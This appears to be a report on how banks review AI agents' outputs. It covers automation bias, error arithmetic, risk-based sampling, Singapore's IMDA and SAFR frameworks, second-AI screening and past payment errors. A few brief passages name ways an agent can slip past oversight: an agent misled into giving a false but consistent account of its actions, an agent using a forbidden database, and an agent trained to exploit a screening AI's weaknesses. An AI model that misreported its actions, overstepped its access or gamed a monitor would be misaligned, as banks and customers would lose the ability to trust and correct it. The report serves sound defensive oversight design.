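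A better interface may make checking quicker. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people who checked the work of agents that operate a computer found errors faster with a redesigned interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable. That is mildly encouraging, because a bank controls the interface and decides how far its reviewers are accountable.

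### What bankers say

Bankers are worried about automation bias, but there is little sign that they have measured it. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) draws on an April survey of 230 US bank professionals, most of them senior. When asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34% chose automation bias, 27% misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% shadow AI, which usually means tools that staff use without approval. The survey shows which of these four risks managers fear most, but it doesn't show how often reviewers make mistakes.

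Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told Crosman in June that she had thought incentives or skills were more likely to be the top answer. The two most popular answers may be partly the same problem, since Duffus expects people to defer to the AI if their employer rewards them for speed.

Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told Crosman that the worry used to be AI systems making things up. Now, he said, the output is so good that "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should." Leigh Coney, a consultant, says experts in particular can miss errors because they learn to recognise good work quickly, so an output with the right structure and a professional tone can pass without deeper analysis.

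Briana Elsass, a technology executive at BMO whose team has tested agents, also expects people to become familiar with agents and reliant on them. In American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*, she calls for continually comparing agents' results with the expected ones.

Careful checking can take more time than the agent saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University described an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank would have done better without the agent, but Hall sees commercial pressure to report only the three minutes.

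### When a more accurate agent leads to more missed errors

In the example, a reviewer who reads 30 outputs a day at a 2% error rate sees about one error every 1.7 working days. If the bank had the 34 reviewers it needs to read every alert, all 20 of the day's errors would reach a reviewer. Reviewers who caught 80% of them would miss four, and reviewers who caught 40%, close to the rate in the programming experiment, would miss 12.

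A better agent makes fewer errors, but each remaining error may be harder to catch. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same reviewer would meet one error about every 17 working days, and in between would get little practice at spotting errors and have little reason to suspect one. The remaining errors would probably also be subtler, since developers tend to find and fix the obvious ones first. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying very accurate output can rise for similar reasons.

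The number of missed errors equals the number of alerts times the agent's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss. The table applies this formula to 1,000 alerts a day, using assumed detection rates.

| Agent's error rate | Errors a day | Detection rate | Errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 2% | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 1% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 60% | 4 |
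| 1% | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

If the agent's error rate halves from 2% to 1% and detection falls from 80% to 60%, the bank still misses four errors a day. If detection falls to 40%, it misses six, two more than before. At an error rate of 0.2%, though, the bank misses at most two errors a day, even if its reviewers catch nothing.

The baggage experiment fits this pattern. Targets became 50 times rarer and people missed four times as large a share of them, so for the same number of bags, they would have missed about a twelfth as many targets. A large improvement in an agent should therefore reduce the number of errors reviewers miss, but a modest one could increase it if reviewers relax.

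All of this assumes that the number of alerts stays the same. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Whether checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to call people complacent. Nobody can watch everything at once, and it makes sense to check less often on something that rarely fails, so even an ideal observer would miss some failures. On this view, a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person checked less often than the ideal observer would have.

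A bank can work out roughly when a review is worth its cost. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the chance that a review catches an error, *H* the harm that catching it prevents and *c* the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

If a 12-minute review costs £10, the agent is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of errors, a review is worth its cost when the average error would do more than £625 of harm. If the agent is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the average error would have to do more than £6,250 of harm. For some alerts, a bank could reasonably decide to skip human review, provided the law allows it.

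Ordinary users of AI make similar calculations. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 of them before the programming experiment. The users said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry or when the system had been doing well. Some chose to check less, but others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention.

One reply to Moray and Inagaki is to calculate the ideal checking rate and compare people's actual checking with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation checked in a way that incurred higher penalties under the model. The result depends on the penalties the model assigns, so it doesn't settle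 the dispute.

The mistakes of Skitka's students are harder to excuse. When the aid gave them a wrong instruction, accurate instruments on the same screen showed that it was wrong. The students were busy steering, but they could have caught the error with a glance at those instruments.

A reviewer's reasonable decision to skip a file may also be unreasonable for the bank. The reviewer saves 12 minutes, while the bank, its customer or the victim of a crime bears most of the harm if the agent was wrong. Bastani and Cachon, whose analysis *Flow-by-Flow* cites, show that firms must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. Reviewers also don't choose when their minds wander, so a lapse can happen on a file where a missed error does serious harm.

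Moray and Inagaki's objection is a good defence of a bank that works out which alerts it can reasonably leave unread, but it doesn't excuse one that assigns every alert to a reviewer, reports that all of them are checked and leaves tired reviewers to decide which to skip. The objection is also a reason not to blame reviewers too quickly, since a low detection rate may mean that they were careless or may mean that the evidence they needed was not in the file.

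### Whether a person improves on the agent alone

Reviewers also change correct outputs, as some did with BNY's payments agent. If reviewers in the example caught 40% of the 20 errors, they would correct eight. If they also wrongly changed 1% of the 980 correct outputs, they would introduce about ten new errors, leaving the bank with more errors than if nobody had reviewed the outputs. Similarly, AI advice in the tissue study led experts to correct 29 wrong judgements but abandon 38 right ones, so on that measure they would have done slightly better without it.

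The best evidence on people and AI working together comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4, now an old model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The third, from 2026, tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but again they did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

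On this evidence, people often do better with AI than without it, but adding a person to a strong AI does not reliably improve the result. Explanations do not necessarily help either. *AI Consilium* describes another experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

These results may not apply to bank alerts. Medical trials of this kind usually give the doctor and the AI the same written case, but a bank's reviewer may know something that is not in the file, such as how a local trade handles cash, or may be able to ask the customer's relationship manager. Using that extra information gives the reviewer a much better chance of improving on the agent's work than rereading the same evidence does.

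Some errors also do more harm than others. If most of the ten spoiled outputs were alerts that the reviewer wrongly moved from "close" to "investigate", the bank would mainly lose some investigators' time. The eight corrections could justify that loss if several of them stopped the bank from overlooking a crime.

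## Deciding which outputs a person reviews

A bank that can't have every output read properly has to decide which ones are most useful for its reviewers to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how agents can act faster and in greater numbers than people can meaningfully scrutinise. People then oversee the agents in name only. In the example, ten reviewers can properly read 30% of the day's alerts. If the agent took on another 1,000 alerts a day and the bank hired no more reviewers, they could properly read 15%.

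### Four ways to treat an output

A bank can do one of four things with an output:

- block it, so that the action never happens
- hold it until a person approves it
- let it take effect and flag it, so that a person looks at it soon afterwards
- let it take effect, and later read a random sample of outputs like it

Blocking takes none of a reviewer's time. It suits anything the bank already knows the agent should never do, such as paying someone on a sanctions list. Software should enforce the block, because an agent can misread a written instruction or lose track of it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, makes the same recommendation in its cross-sector *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (published in January 2026 and expanded in May). One of the framework's case studies describes Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong whose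 agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, and secure hardware stops anything outside the agent's authority.

Holding an output for review gives the most protection, provided the reviewer checks it well, but the customer has to wait. Flagging helps only if the bank can still correct an error when someone reviews it. Sampling does little for individual customers because most errors fall outside the sample and go uncorrected. Its main use is estimating how often the agent is wrong.

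The bank also has to decide what happens to a held output when nobody is available to approve it. IMDA suggests denying the action by default. That is fairly safe when the action is closing an alert, because the alert stays open. For a loan application, "deny" has to mean that the agent makes no decision, not that the bank refuses the applicant.

### Sorting a bank's outputs

To decide which outputs a person reviews, a bank mainly considers how much harm a wrong output could do, whether the bank could undo that harm, whether the case is unusual, whether the output has a legal effect on a customer, and how quickly the bank must act.

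Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, used a shorter list for its own IT requests, according to IMDA. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a cross-section of them. For another 30%, the agent works out what is wrong and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

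Dayos sorted its requests by risk first, and the percentages resulted from that sorting. A bank should also start with risk. If reviewers don't have enough hours to check every output that needs approval, the bank needs to add reviewers or give the agent less work. Raising the threshold for approval until the queue fits the staff would mean that the threshold mostly reflected staffing instead of risk.

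The table applies the five tests to four outputs. The treatments are suggestions, and no regulator prescribes them.

| Output | What matters most | Usual treatment | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | A mistake can do serious harm and stay hidden | Let it run and sample later | Hold the riskiest alerts |
| Refusing credit to an individual | Legal effect on the applicant | Hold for a real decision by a person | Let it run where the law allows it and the applicant can appeal to a person |
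| Making a payment | Money is hard to recover, and speed often matters | Let small payments to known payees run, and flag odd ones | Hold large payments and new payees; block anything outside the agent's authority |
| Sending a customer a letter | The bank can't unsend it | Let routine replies run and sample later | Hold letters that reject a complaint or promise money; block any mention of a report to the authorities |

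If a bank can't review all of an agent's proposals for handling alerts, it should generally use its review time on the proposals to close them. An investigator will see the case anyway when the agent proposes "investigate", but nobody has a reason to look at an alert again once it is closed. The bank can reopen a closed alert at any time, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and by the time the police ask about the customer, the money may be long gone.

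**Refusing credit** is the only one of the four outputs for which the law may decide whether a person reviews it. An EU lender needs a person to make a real decision unless an exception applies, while a UK lender has more freedom to automate. Neither speed nor the size of the loan changes these rules. The bank might also want a person to review large approvals, because its own money is at risk.

Payments show why one rule for a whole type of output is too crude. An agent that pays the same electricity bill every month needs very little supervision. But if the electricity company's bank details have changed since last month, that is a common sign of fraud, even though the amount and the payee's name may look normal. The change in details matters more here than the size of the payment. IMDA describes how Tencent, the Chinese technology company, handles a similar problem in its coding agent.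 A developer can approve a type of command in advance, but the system can ask for approval again if a later command of that type looks suspicious.

If a payment has to arrive within seconds, holding it for a person to review amounts to refusing it. The bank then has to rely on limits it sets beforehand, perhaps including a low cap on what the agent can send without approval.

**Sending communications** is among the irreversible actions that IMDA says may need approval, along with making payments and permanently deleting data. A letter can commit the bank to a refund or reveal one customer's details to another. It can also tell a customer that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering, and telling them is a crime in many countries. A reviewer who sees hundreds of well-written letters could easily miss such a disclosure, so it is safer not to give the agent that writes letters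 access to those reports.

### Singapore's four levels of human involvement

The January version of the Singapore framework sets out four levels of involvement, and IMDA gives each a short name:

- "Agent proposes, human operates": a person directs and approves every step.
- "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
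- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails, for example when a payment exceeds a set amount.
- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The levels on the list range from strict human-in-the-loop to loose human-on-the-loop. A bank can use several levels for one agent. For example, the payments agent might need approval to pay a new payee but not to pay the electricity bill.

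Under the middle two levels, the bank has to choose the checkpoints where the agent must stop and wait for a person. In May, IMDA listed four kinds: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. One example of unusual behaviour is an agent opening a database outside its normal work. DBS worries that an agent might use a forbidden database, and this checkpoint would make that agent stop.

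People can also review agents' work before it is finished. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where its clients' wealth came from. According to IMDA, people review the work after the agents have assessed the income and financial documents, and a person must also approve the final memo. If an agent misreads a tax return, a reviewer can correct the mistake at the first review, before anyone has to check a long memo based on the wrong income.

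The framework is voluntary and not specific to banks. It leaves the hardest choices to the organisation, such as how large a payment must be to count as high-stakes. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, which makes the choice of checkpoints more important.

### How SAFR checks an action before it happens

SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) is a more detailed model for financial firms. MAS, Singapore's central bank, published it as a white paper on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and OCBC.

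SAFR is an industry model. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. MAS's guidelines on AI risk are a separate document.

The model puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the system that would carry it out. Before paying a supplier £40,000, for example, an agent must submit a structured record of the proposed action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. SAFR calls this record the governance envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the four components that then process it.

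1. **Agent identity.** The system checks that the request comes from an agent on the bank's register. If an unknown program has sent it, nothing else needs checking.
2. **Controls repository.** This is the bank's rulebook in a form that software can apply. It combines the bank's policies, legal requirements, product rules and any limits the customer has set. For the supplier, it might contain a payment limit of £50,000 and a rule about changed bank details.
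3. **Disposition engine.** The engine compares the proposed payment with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. It can deny the payment, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed under observation. If the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, the engine might escalate the payment even though it is under the limit.
4. **Audit log.** The system records the decision in a log that it can add to but not rewrite, and that shows any tampering.

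The four outcomes are close to the four treatments above. Deny means block, escalate means hold, and observe means run and flag. A bank can use the log to sample payments that were executed automatically.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors the engine is meant to weigh: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is new or anomalous. The log should hold the envelope, the agent's authority, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. Those times would let a bank see how long escalated payments waited for a person. Boksic's employer sells software that monitors traffic between computer systems, and the article is partly an advertisement for it, but Boksic fairly points out that an engine can't detect an unusual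 action unless the bank has already recorded what is usual.

According to Fintech News Singapore, banks can build the checkpoint by designing the agent to produce an envelope before every action, or by putting a gateway in front of their systems to intercept requests from agents they already have. A gateway seems better for older agents or ones from a supplier, because the bank may be unable to redesign them.

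One weakness of SAFR as a way to decide what people review is that the agent writes its own envelope, so its account of the evidence could be wrong. Boksic reports that the white paper describes a version of this problem, in which an attacker manipulates the agent into giving a false but consistent account of what it did. An independent record of the agent's queries would help to expose a false account.

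The other weakness is that permission is easier to check than judgement. If an agent is allowed to close alerts and has attached the right documents, its proposal may pass every fixed rule even though the agent has misunderstood where the customer's money came from. SAFR allows for checks on the quality of the evidence, but these are often probabilistic, so they can be wrong too. The approach is most convincing for payments, where a program can verify a limit or an approved payee.

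Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have applied SAFR to payments, treasury work, wealth management and dealings with clients, and describes the benefits as efficiency and consistency. There seem to be no published figures yet for how many errors the checkpoint catches or how often it stops a correct action.

### Splitting 300 reviews among 1,000 alerts

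The bank in the example has ten reviewers, not the 34 it would need to read every alert properly. One sensible split of their 300 daily reviews would be:

- 200 reviews for the riskiest alerts
- 60 for alerts drawn at random from the other 800
- 40 for tests of the reviewers and for second reviews

A ranking puts the alerts in order of risk, and could use the amount of money, the countries involved, the customer's history and how unusual the transaction is. At least part of the ranking should come from facts that the agent can't influence. Otherwise, an agent that misreads a customer's file could also rank the alert as safe, and no person would review it.

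Suppose the ranking places 16 of the day's 20 errors among the riskiest 200 alerts. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see, they catch 12 of the 16. The four errors outside that group are scattered among the other 800 alerts, and the random sample usually won't include them, so about eight errors a day get through. If the bank had drawn all 260 alerts at random, reviewers would have seen about five errors and caught about four.

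The figure of 200 is the number of alerts ten reviewers can manage in a day. If the bank thinks 250 alerts a day are too dangerous to close without a person reviewing them, this split is wrong and it needs about two more reviewers.

Spending 60 reviews on alerts ranked as safe lets the bank check whether the ranking works. If people read only the riskiest alerts, a new method of laundering money through ordinary-looking accounts could go unnoticed among the other 800 for months.

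Over 20 working days, the random sample reaches 1,200 alerts. If the reviewers find no errors in it, the bank can work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Let *p* be the share of these lower-risk alerts on which the agent is wrong. If reviewers notice every error, the chance of finding none in 1,200 is

(1 − *p*)^1,200.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.25%. At any higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely, so 0.25% is the 95% upper bound. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the size of the sample.)

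But reviewers don't notice every error. If they catch only 75%, the bound is 0.25% divided by 0.75, or about 0.33%. The next table shows what a clean sample means at three detection rates.

| Share of errors reviewers catch | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day this allows among the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 2 |
| 75% | 0.33% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 0.62% | 5 |

A bank needs to know what share of errors its reviewers detect before it can judge how much a sample in which they found no errors shows. If they do no better than the programmers who caught 39% of hidden defects, up to five errors a day could go unnoticed among the alerts that the bank considers safe.

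The sample is more informative when it contains errors. If the ranking did no better than chance, about 16 of the day's errors would fall among the other 800 alerts. The sample would then contain about 24 errors over the 20 days, and reviewers who caught 75% would find 18. With the good ranking they would find four or five, so a bank could tell the two rankings apart within a month.

A sample of 1,200 alerts can miss rare errors. An error that affects one alert in 2,000 would occur about eight times among the 16,000 lower-risk alerts in that period, and there is a better than even chance that the sample would include none of them. The bound also applies only to the agent as it was during those 20 days, so if the supplier changes the underlying model on day 15, the bank should start counting again.

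The sample of alerts has to be random. Reviewers who pick the alerts themselves may choose short files at the end of a long day. Software should draw the sample after the agent has finished, and it may help to mix the sampled alerts into the main queue without a label, because a reviewer who knows that an alert comes from the "safe" group has even less reason to expect an error.

### Sending people the cases the agent gets wrong

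Many systems choose cases for review by confidence. The agent, or another program that scores its work, estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and people review the answers that score below a threshold. This method costs little and is easy to explain. It works if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Language models are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right. Reid and colleagues list this as a known weakness, along with fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording. A bank can test an agent's calibration on old cases, but that won't show how the agent behaves when criminals try something new.

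Even a well-calibrated score doesn't account for how likely the reviewer is to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two alerts. On alert A, the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong and the reviewer has an 8% chance. On alert B, the agent has a 6% chance of being wrong, but the reviewer knows this kind of business well and has only a 1% chance. If the reviewer checks alert A, where the agent is less sure, the expected number of errors across the two alerts is 0.14 (0.08 + 0.06). If the reviewer checks alert B instead, it is 0.11 (0.10 + 0.01).

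"Learning to defer" methods train a system to make this comparison. The system uses past decisions to learn which cases a person is likely to handle better than it would, and passes those cases to the person. Early versions mostly assumed one expert with unlimited time, so they are not much help to a bank whose reviewers have a queue of cases.

Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, have tackled the problem of limited time. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves and colleagues assign cases across a team of fraud analysts and a machine. Their method has two stages. A model first estimates how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on each case, which lets it allow for one analyst's strengths and another's blind spots. It treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as different mistakes with different costs:

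expected cost = (chance of missing a fraud × cost of a missed fraud) + (chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm).

An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases together. It searches for the lowest total expected cost while giving each case to one decision-maker and keeping each analyst within their capacity. An analyst who is best at everything will not get every case, because the program assigns that person the cases where their time makes the most difference.

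The team tested the method on simulated groups of nine analysts and found that it reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. That is a useful gain without any extra staff. But simulated analysts don't get tired or become careless as the machine improves, so the figure is likely to be different with real people, and quite possibly lower.

A bank often learns about a missed fraud because the customer complains about the missing money. If an agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, there may be no complaint and no later correction, so the bank would have to train the system on reviewers' past decisions, including their mistakes.

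Confidence scores and learning to defer both fail when the agent is confidently wrong. Suppose a gang begins to move money through dental practices, using payments that resemble ordinary patient fees. The agent has processed thousands of those fees, so it closes the alerts with high confidence. A deferral system trained on the same history will also predict that the agent is right, so neither method would send the alerts to a person.

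Suppose the bank gives its 200 priority reviews to the alerts on which the agent is least confident, and these contain 12 of the day's 20 errors. The agent is confident about the other eight. Better reviewers could catch more of the 12, but not the eight that priority review leaves out. The random sample would include only about one of those eight every two days. Over 20 days, it would still contain about 12 high-confidence errors, enough to warn the bank that the agent is making mistakes its confidence scores don't flag.

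Choosing the right cases also achieves little if the reviewer sees the agent's answer first and copies it.

Confidence probably works best as one factor in the risk ranking. A low score can move an alert up the queue, but a person should still review a large transfer to a new company even when the score is high.

### Using a second AI to screen the first

A second AI could read all 1,000 alerts and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose it flags 80% of the agent's 20 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct outputs. Reviewers would receive 65 alerts, 16 of them with errors. Reading them would take 13 hours, or a little over a day's work for two people. That is less work than reading 200 alerts to see the same number of errors.

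The calculation depends on the second AI detecting what the first one missed. If both would misread ten of the 20 cases in the same way, the screen can work only on the other ten, and it flags 80% of those, or eight.

There is good reason to expect different models to share errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure covers only questions both models got wrong, so it doesn't show what share of one model's errors a second model would miss. For an alert with only two possible answers, two wrong models would always agree. Still, the study suggests that different models have some of the same blind spots, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears.

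Reid and colleagues also describe a study by Barrak that is closer to what a bank would build. Barrak tested a chain in which one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised it. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. Models also tend to go along with an apparent consensus. A screening AI that reads the agent's well-argued case for closing an alert may accept it, as a person might.

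The two systems may also rely on the same bad evidence. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires, and a large financial institution in Hong Kong uses it. A second language model checks whether each answer is supported by the documents the agent found. According to IMDA, early versions made mistakes because some of those documents had expired. A checker may pass a wrong answer because it matches an expired policy. The developers fixed this by organising the documents so that the system used only current ones.

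A bank can reduce the overlap between the two systems by using models from different developers, though the study of 350 models suggests that some overlap will remain. It can give the second AI the original evidence and have it reach its own answer before it sees the agent's. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking the final output against the original task, since every agent in a chain may do its own part correctly while the whole chain answers the wrong question. The bank should not train the agent to pass the screening AI's checks, because the agent may then learn to exploit that AI's weaknesses.

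Ordinary software is often a better screen for simple facts. A program that compares two dates of birth will not repeat a language model's mistakes about a customer's file, and running it on every alert costs almost nothing.

The safest way to use a second AI is to let it add alerts to the reviewers' queue but never remove any. A person reviews every alert on which it disagrees with the agent, while alerts on which they agree keep their place in the risk ranking and their chance of being in the random sample. This saves less time than letting the two systems clear the alerts they agree on, but a person may still see a mistake that both systems make.

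## Choosing reviewers and giving them authority

The best reviewers are usually the employees who did the work before the bank introduced the agent. They need the authority to reject its output, and someone else has to test how well they check it.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who used to do the task | Knows the work, but has to learn how the agent fails | Good, unless the employee gains from a particular answer | Moderate | Rejects good work because it looks unfamiliar |
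| Dedicated review team | Sees many of the agent's errors, but may know customers less well | Good | High to set up | Boredom, and skills that fade |
| Specialist in compliance or credit | Deepest on difficult cases | Good | High per case | Becomes a bottleneck, then skims |
| Manager who owns the agent | Knows the agent better than the files | Poor | Low on paper | Approves in bulk |
| Second line | Strong on rules and risks, weaker on daily work | Good until it starts approving outputs | High | Ends up judging its own decisions |

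The first two options combine well. A bank can form a review team from its former alert analysts, who already know how to recognize an innocent explanation for a cash deposit. Working as a team also helps them spot patterns. An analyst who sees the agent confuse two people with the same name may consider it unimportant until a colleague mentions a similar case.

A manager who owns an agent has a conflict of interest when reviewing its work, because every rejection makes the manager's project look worse. BNY gives each of its digital employees a human supervisor, which is a sensible way to make someone responsible for the agent, but the supervisor shouldn't be the only person who checks the agent's riskier work.

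The reviewer who knows the most about a case may also not be independent. A relationship manager knows a corporate borrower better than anyone else at the bank, and is well placed to notice errors about the business in a draft credit memo. But relationship managers often have targets for new lending, so a credit officer without such targets should make the final decision.

For the four outputs in the previous section, the choices might be:

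- **Closing an alert:** a team of former alert analysts.
- **Refusing credit to an individual:** a loan officer who has the authority to approve the same loan.
- **Making a payment:** someone in payment operations who neither requested the payment nor set up the payee.
- **Sending a letter:** customer service staff, with a complaints specialist for letters that reject a complaint.

### Why the second line should test the review

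If risk or compliance staff approve the agent's outputs, the bank loses its independent judge of those approvals, because the same staff report to the board on how many errors get through. Business staff may also check less carefully if they expect compliance to catch what they miss.

Many banks depart from this division by having compliance staff investigate money-laundering alerts and credit risk officers in the second line approve large loans. The lending arrangement makes sense because the people who win the business should not have the final say on whether it is safe. A bank that keeps either arrangement needs someone else to test the review, such as a separate testing team with a different head, internal audit or, at a small bank, an outside firm.

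### What a reviewer needs

The law already requires competence and authority for some of this work, but a bank has to turn those words into a job description.

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, skill in the underlying task mattered more than experience with AI agents. This suggests that a bank should choose reviewers who can already investigate money-laundering alerts and teach them about the agent, rather than choose people for their AI skills.

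Reviewers still have to learn how the agent they review fails. A new reviewer could work through several dozen of its past mistakes with the original files open. General warnings that AI can be wrong are a poor substitute, as Skitka's experiment suggested.

Reviewers also need the source records and enough time to read them. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can check whether it is coherent, but not whether it is true. Access to some records the agent did not use also helps, because the evidence the agent collected often doesn't show what it missed.

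Reviewers need to be able to reject an output without a manager's consent. If rejecting takes a conversation with a manager and approving takes one click, tired reviewers will approve. Software that requires a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the agent has the same effect. A manager can be allowed to overrule a rejection afterwards, in writing and under their own name.

Reviewers will sometimes use this freedom wrongly. A mistake about an alert does little harm, because the alert stays open. A wrongly rejected payment could make a client miss a deadline, so the bank needs someone available who can reconsider it quickly.

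### When targets reward speed

Suppose the bank in the example pays a bonus to reviewers who finish 45 alerts a day. In six productive hours, that leaves eight minutes per alert. A reviewer who still takes 12 minutes never earns the bonus, while one who approves everything unread earns it easily. If all 45 came from the 200 riskiest alerts, 16 of which the agent gets wrong, the second reviewer would let through three or four errors a day. A manager sees the number of finished alerts every evening, but nobody may ever discover those errors.

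Paying reviewers for rejections would create the opposite problem, since they would find fault with correct work. A bank is safer using the number of finished alerts only to plan staffing, and judging reviewers by their results on cases where it knows the right answer.

The conflict can also affect a whole department. US Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, basing the cap on staff numbers rather than risk. In 2018 it agreed to pay $613 million in penalties to US authorities over this and other failings. Two years later FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. According to FinCEN, subordinates had warned the officer about the cap.

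No AI agent was involved, but a bank could easily repeat the mistake with AI agents if the executive who pays for reviewers also sets the risk threshold above which an alert needs review. The second line of defence should have to agree to that threshold.

### Three approvals for Revlon's loan

Adding another approver, as many banks do after a serious error, may not prevent the next one. Citibank had three approvers when it made one of the most expensive payment mistakes in banking history.

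Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020 it had to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the payment was part of a restructuring of $1.8 billion in loans, most of which were not due for another three years.

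Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 ruling in Manhattan federal court describes what each person did. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily handle this restructuring. The workaround was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, but divert the principal (the amount borrowed) into an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would leave the bank.

To divert the principal, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", as Citibank's written instructions stated. The first person, who worked for a contractor in India, filled in only the "principal" field.

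The second person, a colleague at the same contractor, checked the entry and also believed that one field was enough. The colleague then emailed a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware for the third approval and wrote that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager shared the mistaken belief and replied, "Looks good, please proceed."

When the second person went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that "funds will be sent out of the bank", but did not state the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning probably looked routine, and the second person clicked to continue. Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

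The bank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they were entitled to keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, and Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

The three people seem to have missed the error because they all checked the entry, or a description of it, against the same wrong rule, not because they were careless. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too, but a clerk who knew nothing about Flexcube could have stopped it by comparing the amount about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million it was supposed to send.

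### The third person and the $81 trillion

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing both missed the error. Fortune (2025) reported that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after it was posted. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later.

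The Financial Times reported that staff had used a rarely needed backup screen on which the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The person entering the payment was supposed to delete them.

According to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, Citigroup called the credit an inputting error and said that so large a payment would not have gone through anyway. That is plausible, since $81 trillion is far more than any bank has. The limits that would have blocked that payment might not have stopped a mistaken credit of $81,000, which would also have been much harder to see in the balances.

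The third employee succeeded where the third approver of the Revlon payment failed, probably because they had different evidence. The Revlon approver reviewed the same entry that two colleagues had already accepted, while the employee in 2024 was looking at balances, which showed the error regardless of what anyone believed about the input screen.

### Whether more approvers help

In theory, if each reviewer catches 75% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, adding a second reviewer cuts the share of errors missed from 25% to about 6% (25% × 25%).

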